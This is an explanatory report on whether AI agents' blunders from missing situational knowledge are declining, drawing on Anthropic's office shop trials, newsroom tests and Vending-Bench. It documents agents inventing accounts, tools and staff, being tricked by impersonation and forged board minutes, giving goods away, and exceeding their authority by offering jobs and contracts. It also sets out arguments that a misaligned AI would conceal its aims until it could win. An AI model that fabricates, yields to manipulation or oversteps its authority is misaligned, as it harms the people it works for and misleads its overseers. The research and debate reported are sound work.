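# How fast AI agents' blunders from missing situational knowledge are declining

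## What is a situational blunder, and which claim about AI risk depends on it?

AI agents are language models that act over many steps, through tools such as email, web search and payment, with little human direction. Researchers have tested such agents by putting them in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment lasted about a month in the spring of 2025. An employee half-jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and other employees joined in. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. It bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's sharpest loss of value that month.

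A person minding the shop would have looked up the supplier's price first, and the agent could have done so with its web search tool. Its mistake was a situational blunder, which is a mistake that an agent would probably not have made if it had known, or looked up, a fact about its situation. Some writers who doubt that AI will bring catastrophe expect an AI with hostile aims to make similar blunders, so that its first attempts would fail where people could see them. How reassuring this is depends on how fast such blunders are disappearing.

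### What an agent has to go on

Situational knowledge means facts about the particular place, people, stock, rules and history an agent deals with. General knowledge is what the model learned in training. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had surely seen the density of tungsten in its training text, but not the price a supplier would charge for a tungsten cube that week. Anthropic gave the agent some local facts in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. These included the agent's opening balance, the address of its storeroom, the machine's capacity of about ten products per slot, and the hourly fee Andon Labs charged for physical labour. The agent had to find out most other things for itself.

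Scaffolding is everything engineers build around a model to make it an agent, including prompts, tools, memory, checklists and sometimes other agents. In shops, an important piece of scaffolding is customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps a structured record of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. The first office shop had no CRM, and Anthropic proposed adding one afterwards.

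Agents need such records because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. A month of messages and orders exceeds that limit, so the experimenters gave Claudius tools for keeping notes on things like balances and projected cash flow. Another remedy is compaction, in which software replaces the agent's long history with a shorter summary when the window fills up. The summary may leave out a supplier's minimum order or a promise to a customer, and the agent then works as if it had never seen either.

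An agent can lack a fact because nobody supplied it, because it never looked, or because it once had the fact and lost it. A better model might be more likely to look, but it would help less if the agent's records were gone. This is one reason to separate the effect of newer models from that of better scaffolding.

### A working test

A mistake is a situational blunder if the same model would have acted differently with a specific missing fact in front of it when it decided. In a simulation, a researcher can test this directly by restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake, inserting the fact, and rerunning the decision several times. With a real shop, someone has to judge whether the fact would have changed the decision. The metal cubes mistake seems to qualify, because an agent instructed to make a profit would probably have quoted a higher price if it had seen the supplier's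 price next to the customer's request.

Two other kinds of mistake can look like situational blunders in the accounts. One comes from eagerness to please. An employee asked Claudius why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It had the relevant fact, and Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. The other kind comes from weak reasoning. Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3.00 beside an employee fridge that held the same drink for free, and carried on after a customer pointed this out. More information of that sort would hardly have helped, since the agent had just been given the fact it needed.

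Many cases mix all of these. Anthropic partly blamed the cube episode on Claudius's eagerness to give customers what they wanted, and Claudius also gave away one tungsten cube, which a price list would not have prevented. Claudius may have brought back the discount codes out of the same eagerness, or it may have lost track of its own announcement; Anthropic counted learning and memory among the substantial problems of this first trial. Another customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the United States for $15, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. The offer was in the conversation, and Claudius could have found the supplier's price with one search. It is fair to say either that Claudius lacked a fact or that it failed to see that such an offer was worth a search.

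The definition is also somewhat imprecise. A model that learns to check prices before quoting them will make fewer situational blunders, even if it knows no more at the start. The definition rightly counts this as improvement, since what matters is whether the fact informs the decision. But it means that two careful people could sort the same month of shop records and arrive at different totals. That disagreement might explain a small fall in blunders between one trial and the next, but not a large one.

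### The visible-failure claim

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The visible-failure claim is that the early plans of such an AI would fail in ways people notice, because it would lack situational knowledge. As a chain of premises:

1. Plans that act on the world depend on local facts.
2. Intelligence alone does not supply those facts.
3. An early misaligned AI will lack many of them.
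4. Its plans will therefore fail.
5. People will notice the failures and respond in time.

The argument that missing facts will make an AI's plan fail assumes, without saying so, that the plan requires those facts and that the AI can't learn them along the way. Missing facts alone aren't enough, since people carry out plans in ignorance of all sorts of things.

Most writers who might be cited for this claim hold only part of it. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that intelligence does not supply facts, and that an AI that does not engage with the world "can have thoughts but not results". He called the belief that only a shortage of brainpower holds back progress "thinkism". He wrote that no intelligence could work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because that takes experiments, and living cells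 take months or years to give results. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would likewise learn nothing new without a collider. Simulations do not remove the need for experiments, he argued, because a simulation runs faster than its subject only by leaving something out.

Kelly was writing about the pace of discovery, though, and did not discuss plots by misaligned AIs or whether anyone would notice such plots failing. His examples are also facts that nobody knows yet, and his argument is much stronger for those than for facts like the price of a tungsten cube, which a supplier will tell anyone who asks.

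In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argued that most human power comes from shared discoveries and coordination rather than any one person's intellect. She compared a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average person in America today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Some of this shared knowledge is unwritten. People absorb it from habit and custom, or inherit it in objects such as a factory, which embodies its builders' thinking even though its owner may be unable to explain it. Grace also described a possible future in which the world is too uncertain for plans to work if they are much more complicated than the ones people already manage.

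That is good support for the premise that plans depend on local facts. But Grace presented her points as gaps in an argument, which others might well fill, and her best guess was that AIs would not stay ignorant. She thought they would easily beat people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes an argument that could hold even if AI systems stopped making situational blunders. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them on the need to separate capability from power. They argue that a very capable system may still control little, because people and organisations keep control, and exercising it makes up a growing share of human work. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises their expectation that large economic and social effects will come slowly, because new methods, applications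 and adoption each move at their own speed. That slow pace would give people time to respond, and it does not require AI to be ignorant of anything.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal comes closest to making the whole claim, in the discussion under *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) There, titotal argued that developers remove an AI's faults only in the areas where they use it, and that nobody will correct the geopolitical judgement of a system whose job is to make paperclips. Taking over the world would take a long time and involve many unpredictable people, and it is bound to include tasks for which no adequate training data exist, such as "running a secret globe-spanning conspiracy". On those tasks the AI has to gamble, and sooner or later it loses. If people discover the plan before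 the AI is ready, the plan fails, and each failed attempt puts them on guard against the next.

Even titotal's version differs slightly from the one in the list, because it covers false beliefs and unpractised skills as well as missing local facts. titotal illustrates the difficulty with a robot that has read every manual on backflips and still cannot do one on the first try. Shop trials provide little evidence about unpractised skills, but they are relevant to the narrower question of whether agents act without facts they could have had.

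Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects nearly every step of this argument. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, first posted in June 2022, he argued that a mind much smarter than a human needs far less evidence than a human does. The theoretical limit on what can be learned from evidence is very high. One bit of new information can rule out at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses, so twenty well-chosen bits are enough, in principle, to single out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. He pointed to AlphaZero, which surpassed humanity's accumulated knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also argued that training corrects a system's false beliefs because reality "hits back" at its predictions, but that nothing comparable corrects a goal that looks right in every test and is wrong elsewhere.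 If he is right, misalignment will persist after ignorance has gone away.

Yudkowsky expected a misaligned AI to give no sign of its aims until it was nearly certain of winning. An AI that understands its situation can behave in ways that mislead people, including about how much it understands. He also did not expect a warning to help much. People who had proof that a moderately capable AI was plotting to kill them would still not know how to build a more capable one that wasn't, and a less careful developer might go ahead anyway. He argued that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

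He wrote that no one gets a thousand failed attempts at an act as drastic as destroying all the world's advanced computer chips, because "people will notice". He concluded that any system able to do such a thing must be able to do it without practice. titotal, one of his opponents, starts from much the same observation but concludes that early systems will try it without practice and fail. They disagree about how well an AI can perform a large task that it has never been able to rehearse.

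Several people who replied to titotal made a different objection, one that doesn't assume superintelligence. One of them argued that a capable AI would know its own shortcomings, so it would avoid plans that call for a backflip, or would get some unsuspecting person to train it to do one. Another pointed out that even people who don't care about the harm they cause tend to wait until they are likely to get away with it. An AI that waits produces no visible failure. A third commenter noted that whether an AI can wait depends on how long it expects to have before a rival AI overtakes it. For the shop trials, this makes an agent's ability to notice that it lacks a fact about as important as having the fact.

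### Why the speed of decline matters

In *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, titotal describes two thresholds: a lower one, where an AI can escape its developers' control and attack, and an upper one, where it can win. If the two are far apart, many misaligned systems will fall between them, and some will attack too soon and fail in public. This claim about visible failures holds if situational blunders persist until AIs can do great harm, because the gap between the thresholds then exists. If the blunders disappear before then, the first serious attempt might be a competent one, and the claim becomes much weaker.

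The participants in that discussion disagreed about how wide the space is. One thought it was narrow because AI systems have tended to cross the human range quickly. At Go, they went from beating some good players to beating the best within months. titotal replied that Go is a special case because a program can practise against itself at machine speed. Self-driving cars took far longer than people expected because they could learn about rare events on real roads only slowly, and titotal thought world domination would be more like driving. Running a shop falls between the two. Most of the facts are easy to obtain and feedback comes within days, but the customers are real people and some of them are trying to fool the agent.

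The blunder rate deserves attention even before any plan succeeds. Suppose each decision in a plan carries the same independent chance *b* of a blunder that ruins the plan. A plan of *n* decisions then succeeds with probability (1 − *b*)ⁿ. If *b* is 10%, a plan of 500 decisions almost never succeeds. At 1% it still fails more than 99 times in 100, but at 0.1% it succeeds about 61% of the time. Someone who watched only the outcomes would see almost no change during the first tenfold improvement and a large change during the second. These numbers are only an illustration, because real blunders come in clusters and agents can repair some of them, but long plans generally follow this pattern.

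It also matters where the improvement comes from. Kelly may be right that intelligence does not supply facts, but the visible-failure claim could still fail, because hardly anyone deploys intelligence alone. Businesses give their agents web search, notes, customer records and written procedures to supply the facts, and a misaligned agent could use all of them. It would not have a customer database for its own secret project, however, so evidence from shops is a guide in only one direction. An agent that cannot handle openly available facts is unlikely to handle hidden ones, but an agent that runs a shop without mistakes may still be unable to handle facts that other people are trying to keep from it.

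### Profit, benchmark score and blunder rate

The blunder rate is the number of situational blunders per decision, or per opportunity to blunder. Almost nobody publishes it. For example, Anthropic published a chart of the office shop's net value and a list of notable failures, but not how many prices Claudius quoted or how many of those it had checked. Readers therefore tend to use profit or benchmark scores instead, though either can change while the blunder rate stays the same.

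Profit weights mistakes by their cost, whereas a rate counts them equally. One bad purchase of metal cubes did more damage to the shop than many underpriced bags of crisps would have done. Profit also depends on things unrelated to missing facts. Claudius would have earned $85, before other expenses, by accepting the offer for the Irn-Bru, and an agent with generous margins can blunder every day and still make a profit for the month. Cost is also the wrong weight for the visible-failure claim, because an inexpensive mistake that reveals a plan matters more to that claim than an expensive one nobody sees.

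A benchmark score measures performance on a fixed test. Andon Labs built Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for one year and is scored on its final bank balance. Every model faces the same rules, so the comparison is much fairer than one between two different months in an office. But the score combines everything the model does, so a model that bargains harder with suppliers can score higher than its predecessor while forgetting just as many deliveries. The time horizon also combines different kinds of failure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A failed task lowers it equally whether the model lacked a fact or got the arithmetic wrong.

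Narayanan makes the general point in a set of slides, using the bar exam as his example. A model can pass the exam, but lawyers don't spend all day answering exam questions. He gives two reasons why test results don't show whether a product is useful. One is construct validity, or whether a test measures what people think it measures. The other is the gap between capability, which is what a system can do, and reliability, which is what it does every time. A blunder rate measures reliability. An agent that checks the supplier's price nineteen times out of twenty has the capability, but it may still buy the cubes the one time it doesn't check.

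## What changed between the first and second rounds of Anthropic's office shop?

Anthropic published an account of the shop's first round in June 2025 and of the second that December. By the end of the second round, the agent had largely stopped selling items at a loss. It still accepted false claims from customers, and it offered an employee a job it had no authority to give. Anthropic changed both the model and the tools between rounds, so comparing the rounds cannot separate their effects.

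### The first round, spring 2025

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets stacked on top and an iPad where customers checked themselves out. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it. The agent could search the web, keep notes, use an email tool, change prices on the iPad, and chat on Slack with employees, who asked for things and haggled. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves. The email tool could not reach anyone outside, so they also answered the agent's emails to wholesalers, without telling it that they were the ones replying.

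Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, who founded Andon Labs, described the shop's origins in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality*. They had built the first version in about three days by reusing the code of their simulated vending business. They expected the agent to study its sales figures and choose snacks accordingly, and they had not designed it to take orders. Employees ordered things anyway, so the agent was soon pricing goods that nobody had prepared it to sell. (Petersson remembered the model as Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic's own account has 3.7.)

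The agent did some of this well. Anthropic reported that when someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, the agent quickly found two suppliers, and that it turned down requests for harmful goods. When an employee suggested taking advance orders for special items, it announced a service to do so. It could use its search tool to find a product for a customer, though it had not searched before pricing the metal cubes.

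Anthropic recorded a few other failures. For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to a made-up account on Venmo, a payment app. The New Yorker writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus instead writes in *What Is Claude?* that the agent itself sent money to an invented account. Anthropic's version is probably more accurate, since its staff were the customers. The agent also raised a price in response to high demand only once, increasing Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It reported a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and briefly claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, which Anthropic could not explain.

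Lewis-Kraus wrote that a sell-off of tungsten cubes on a single day in April cut the shop's net worth by 17%. Employees also made up discount codes, which the agent honoured, and one of them got 100% off. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said that a colleague had tricked the agent out of $200 by claiming that it had already promised him a discount. This is one of the shop's clearest situational blunders, because a record of past promises would have shown whether the claim was true, though an agent this eager to please might have paid even with that record.

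### The midpoint, August 2025

When Andon Labs published its *Safety Report* on 28 August 2025, it had seven machines in the offices of AI firms and related businesses, with more than 500 users, and had tried six language models. Total sales had passed $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened.

The most expensive case began when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a happy hour and priced everything, including special orders, at $1. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark said he didn't want anything in stock and asked whether he could buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Another customer, Ben, then asked for a thousand of those credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit, but when Ben told it to redo the maths, it agreed that he should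 get $50,000 of credit.

The agent then let Ben pay his $1,000 bill out of the credit he was buying. After another $13 of happy-hour orders, he still had $48,987 to spend and had apparently paid no money. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000. Yet the agent listed Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash when it wrote to Andon Labs for guidance, after someone questioned whether the happy hour was affordable. In the same message, it estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It eventually cancelled the happy-hour orders, so most of the loss was never realized.

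This mistake hardly meets the working test for a situational blunder, because every number the agent needed was in the conversation, and the agent had written most of them itself. Andon Labs blamed both the agent's wish to please and its poor judgement. At a customer's request, the agent was also opening each message with scores for the customer's trustworthiness and business value, and it seemed to prioritize those scores over profit. Andon Labs found that agents did better after someone reminded them that the shop was supposed to make money. They already had that instruction, so the reminder added no new information, though it may have made the instruction more prominent in a crowded context window.

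Another mistake in the same report was much more a result of missing information. The software connecting the agent to Slack passed on only each user's name, so the agent had almost no way to tell a real profile from a copy. People copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and used it to persuade the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Even without knowing who was asking, the agent could have seen that $5 was a bad price for a MacBook. The order never went through because Andon Labs still had a person confirm every purchase. Human review also stopped an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which an agent proposed to license research algorithms for a customer who pretended to have $1 million to spend.

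Agents also made things up. One running on OpenAI's GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it used an internal tool to fill Amazon shopping carts. It had no such tool, but when pressed it gave a name and a list of inputs for it. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, invented four members of a pricing team and, another time, a safety inspection report. Andon Labs thought the agents did this to satisfy whoever was asking, but described errors about the status of orders as mostly unintentional. Those errors can happen when the correct information has dropped out of the context window, or when the agent fails to check its claim with a tool.

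This evidence is a midpoint only by date, because Andon Labs was writing about several offices and models and picked examples for their interest to safety researchers. One deployment already had a chief executive agent above two others, and several of the agents traded as Vendings and Stuff, the name Anthropic's shop had chosen for itself, so some of the examples may come from the early part of what Anthropic later called its second round.

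### The second round, to December 2025

For the second round, Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent new tools, had it follow set procedures, and put an AI chief executive over it. It did not train the model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against people trying to trick it. The business grew to three cities, with two machines in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic kept changing the set-up, and acknowledged that the boundary between the rounds was not completely clear.

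As this round progressed, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. With customers who acted in good faith, the agent reliably found what they wanted, set prices that left a margin, and completed the sale. It even made money on some kinds of tungsten cube, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought to engrave logos in-house. Exceptions included hats with the shop's name on them, which sold very cheaply for reasons Anthropic could not work out.

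This is good evidence that the worst pricing errors became rarer, though weaker than it first looks. Anthropic combined the profits of all locations, so a good week in San Francisco could offset a bad one in London. A profitable week can also include individual sales at a loss. The business had changed too. It now sold a lot of custom merchandise, much of it at a decent profit.

The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half after Anthropic introduced the AI chief executive, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The drop in discounts may not mean that the agent became harder to persuade, because Anthropic said its employees had also begun to tire of pressing it for deals. Anthropic did not publish how often they asked. If they asked half as often as before, discounts per request fell by 60%, but if they asked a fifth as often, the rate did not change.

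Some employees tired of haggling and caused trouble in other ways. One told the agent that several people were taking items from the fridge without paying. The agent asked which items, so it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as its security officer for $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that $10 was well below California's minimum wage. The agent replied that its chief executive would have to approve the plan anyway. It could have found the minimum wage with one search and asked Andon Labs about its powers for free, but missing knowledge doesn't explain its plan to message unidentified thieves. In a similar case, the agents nearly agreed to an onion contract that American law forbids, and dropped it after an employee told them about the law.

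The agent also ran an election for Anthropic's staff to choose a name for the AI chief executive. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. The agent accepted this without evidence. When the colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", the agent confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job. Anthropic wrote that the people overseeing the project had to take control back from him. Petersson said on Latent Space that the human chief executive resigned the next day. Petersson also recalled that another customer collected 164,000 votes in the same election by convincing the agent that Apple's chief executive had pledged the votes of all his employees.

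The date of the election affects what it shows about newer models. Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that its chief executive agent had been working with the others for months. If that was the agent in Anthropic's office, the election happened early in the round, probably while the shop still ran on Sonnet 4, and is poor evidence about Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave no dates for the security guard or onion incidents, so readers cannot tell which model was responsible for those either.

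### The newsroom trial, November and December 2025

Anthropic's employees were no longer trying very hard, so the company lent the shop to some journalists. The reporter Joanna Stern stocked the machine for three weeks from mid-November and described the test in the Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The business started with $1,000. The newsroom first tested a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and needed Stern's approval for purchases. After a week, Anthropic switched to a version with Sonnet 4.5 and the AI chief executive, and let the agent place orders of up to $80 without approval.

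While only a handful of people were talking to it, the Sonnet 3.7 agent was strict. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions and explained that cigarettes need a licence. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the conversation. Over more than 140 messages, one of them persuaded the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced that everything would be free for two hours. A colleague then cited a nonexistent Journal rule and told the agent to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. Around the same time, it ordered a PlayStation, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. It also told a member of staff that it had left cash for her beside the machine.

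By then the shop had lost more than $1,000. The article's headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the Journal returned the PlayStation. Human approval of purchases had saved Andon Labs from the $5 MacBooks, but it made little difference here because the person approving them was a journalist who wanted to see what would happen.

At first, the Sonnet 4.5 version rejected price cuts and special requests. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet machine came back with forged documents. One described the shop as a public-benefit corporation whose purposes included fun for the newsroom. Others were minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. The shop agent warned the chief executive that this looked like fraud, and the chief executive told it to accept nothing until a named board member confirmed the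 meeting. After the two agents discussed it further, the chief executive accepted the board's supposed decision anyway. Everything became free again, and the business went bankrupt. The Wall Street Journal did not report how much each version lost.

This is hard to blame on a missing fact, because the agents had correctly identified the documents as suspicious and named the check that would settle the question, but gave in without doing it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agents lost track of their goals and rules because the context window had filled up. If so, the agents had lost information they once had, as in the cases of mistaken order status. Eagerness to please could explain their giving in equally well.

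The same journalists tried both versions of the shop in the same office within three weeks, which makes this the closest to a fair comparison of any published test of the shop. They needed a false rule to defeat the older version and a set of forged corporate documents to defeat the newer one, which suggests some improvement. But the journalists had also had a week to practise, and the model, the tools and the spending limit all changed together. Because they were trying to bankrupt the shop, their results are weak evidence of how it would have handled ordinary customers.

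### Which blunders declined?

Sorted by type, the recorded cases look like this. The causes are matters of judgement, and where two appear the cases are mixed.

| Type of blunder | First round | Midpoint | Second round, with the newsroom's Sonnet 4.5 version | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost in ordinary trade | Metal cubes priced without research | Overoptimistic price estimates common | Much rarer; hats still sold very cheaply | Missing fact |
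| Discounts and gifts on request | Discount codes back within days; a free tungsten cube | $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | Fewer discounts, more refunds and store credits; everything free in the newsroom | Eagerness to please |
| Passing up a profit | $100 offer for Irn-Bru; Coke Zero beside a free fridge | No case published | No case published | Weak reasoning |
| Making up details | Venmo account; nonexistent colleague | Amazon tool; pricing team; inspection report | No case published | Missing fact and eagerness to please |
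| Believing false claims | Made-up discount codes; $200 for a supposed promise | $5 MacBooks for an impersonator | "Election" of Mihir; forged board minutes | Missing fact and eagerness to please |
| Losing track of orders or decisions | Possibly the return of the discount codes | Wrong information about orders | Warning about fraud abandoned | Missing fact |
| Exceeding the shop's powers or the law | No case published | Email to MIT | Guard at $10 an hour; onion contract | Missing fact and weak reasoning |

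Selling below cost declined most clearly. To avoid it, the agent needed only one number, which was easy to find and which an honest customer had no reason to hide. Outright discounts also declined, although the agent replaced some of them with refunds and credits, and it faced less pressure to give discounts. The agent kept believing false claims throughout, usually because it didn't know a customer was lying. If that pattern is general, agents are improving faster at learning what people would freely tell them than at learning what someone wants to hide. A misaligned agent working against people's wishes would depend heavily on uncovering hidden information.

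The attempts to hire people and sign unlawful contracts were new in the second round, but the agent had not necessarily become worse. Its customers had exhausted the older tricks, and nobody seems to have offered Sonnet 3.7 an onion contract or told it about shoplifters. If anyone had, it might well have made the same mistakes. An empty cell also doesn't mean that a type of mistake had ended. Anthropic published no second-round case of the agent refusing a bargain, as it did with the Irn-Bru, but that may only be because employees found the election more amusing.

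Neither company published a count of blunders per decision, which would settle most of this. They could probably produce a rough one, since the conversations are on Slack and the purchases are on record. Someone would have to check every price the agent quoted against the cost at the time, and verify every customer claim it accepted. For now, the available evidence is a change in weekly margins and a collection of memorable stories. The improvement in ordinary pricing is large enough to believe on that evidence, but the evidence for the other types of blunder is too thin to support a rate of decline.

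The stories also come from shops under unusually close watch. In August 2025 Andon Labs could still read almost every conversation with customers, and it used other AI agents to review the rest of the output. Customers joked about the failures in shared channels. People noticed nearly all the blunders on record, which is some reason for optimism, but nobody knows how many others went unnoticed, since those would rarely be recorded.

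Andon Labs' founders have since given a more favourable picture. On Latent Space, Backlund said that a newer Sonnet model was generally less prone to quoting prices that were too low. He also described the shop agent buying something the chief executive agent had told it not to buy, because it had already begun to check out and did not see the message in time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Petersson as saying that after six months the office machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". Petersson, who has a business to promote, offered no figures.

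The same article describes another newsroom test, held before a conference in June 2026. About 25 editors and reporters at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for attendees, and tried to trick it. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that told it to treat a request as officially approved. This may not show progress since the forged board minutes, because the letter seems to have supported a request for goods that Vendo was already refusing, and Sonnet 3.7 had refused harmful goods too. With dozens of requests arriving at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

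## Do newer models make fewer mistakes in a simulated vending business?

In a simulation, every model can run the same shop, unlike in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs has tested models in a simulated vending machine business since February 2025. On the simulation's current version, the best final balance roughly doubled between November 2025 and July 2026. But the improvement was not steady from one model to the next. In May 2026, a new Claude model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as the model it replaced.

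### The first version, February 2025

Language models could already solve hard problems in a single session, but few businesses had given them jobs lasting weeks or months. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) suspected that the models lacked long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly at a task for a long time. They chose a business where each step is easy, so that failures would probably come from the length of the work. They also had a safety reason for this choice, since in many scenarios where AI becomes dangerous, it first has to acquire money.

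The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. Its machine has twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. The agent searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers to ask what they sell. If it writes to an address that exists in the real world, the simulation looks up that wholesaler online and has OpenAI's GPT-4o write a realistic reply.

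To place an order, the agent must give the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach its storeroom a few days later, and the agent receives an email about the delivery. It then instructs a second AI program, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time.

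A formula determines what customers buy each day. GPT-4o assigns every product a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%. The formula then adjusts for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of goods in the machine, and adds random noise. The agent has to work out these patterns from its own sales.

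A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay its fee for ten days in a row. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, or roughly 22,000 English words, although it can also keep notes. Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times. They scored each run by the agent's final net worth, counting its cash, any money still in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price.

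Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. The other seven models did worse than the one human player, who finished with $844, and four of them ended with less than the $500 they started with. The human had no special preparation and played for five hours through a chat window, using the same tools as the models. The comparison slightly favors Sonnet, because the human got through only 67 simulated days while Sonnet kept selling for an average of 102.

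Results varied widely from run to run. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs, but in at least one of the others it sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within a few days. The human player thought going bankrupt would be very unlikely, however many times they played. That is plausible, but Backlund and Petersson had only one human run, so they could not measure how much people's results vary.

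### How the early agents broke down

Many of the breakdowns began with the same small mistake. When an agent placed an order, it received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to fill the machine. The goods often weren't due until later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have waited for the delivery email or checked the storeroom again that evening.

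This is a clear example of a situational blunder, because the agents didn't know whether the goods had arrived but had a tool for finding out. The mistake itself did almost no harm, and most of the damage came from what the agents did next.

In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Sonnet also mistakenly treated ten days without sales as the condition for ending the business, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that did not exist and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the fee to the FBI as a financial cybercrime. When the simulation prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead.

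The trouble in the worst o3-mini run also started with goods that had not arrived. Later, the agent stopped using its tools correctly, and for about 1,300 messages it kept writing that it would move on to the next day without doing so. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom once, before a delivery, and concluded that the supplier had kept its money. It emailed legal threats every day, shortening its deadlines from thirty days to one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in despair about being down to its last few dollars, though it still had about half its starting money.

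Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar collapse. After hundreds of useless messages, it reread an old delivery email and noticed that it was dated after the failed attempt to fill the machine. The agent tried again and made some sales. This was close to an unplanned run of the working test for a situational blunder, because the agent acted differently once it took in the missing fact.

If an agent can't recover, one blunder may be enough to ruin a plan, as the simple formula for plans of many decisions assumes. An agent that blunders just as often but recovers most of the time will complete far longer plans. So scores could improve because agents recover better, even if their blunder rate stays the same.

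Backlund and Petersson found little sign that the agents failed because their context windows had filled up. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its window was full. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link. A side experiment with windows of different sizes also gave no evidence that larger windows would have helped.

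A high score does not rule out blunders either. In Sonnet's best run, the most profitable of the whole experiment, the agent carefully tracked its sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends, which the human player had missed. But when the machine ran low, it ordered more goods from wholesalers instead of using the stock already in its storeroom.

### Vending-Bench 2: a full year and dishonest suppliers

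In November 2025, Andon Labs replaced the first version with a longer and harder one. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it now has to trade for a simulated year. That takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a short summary of the design. Andon Labs instructs the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, and warns that it cannot reverse payments.

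Over the year, the agent finds suppliers by searching and sending emails, as before, but some now quote unreasonable prices, or attract it with one offer and then substitute a worse one. It has to negotiate even with the others. Deliveries it has paid for may arrive late or never. The agent also stocks the machine and sets prices, and how well those prices work depends on the season and the weather. Some customers demand refunds. The agent can write notes and set reminders to help it plan.

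Andon Labs runs each model five times and averages the bank balances at the end of the year. Unlike in the first version, unsold stock doesn't count towards the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, republishes the scores in *Vending-Bench 2*, along with Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year. The human baseline for the first version came from a person actually playing.

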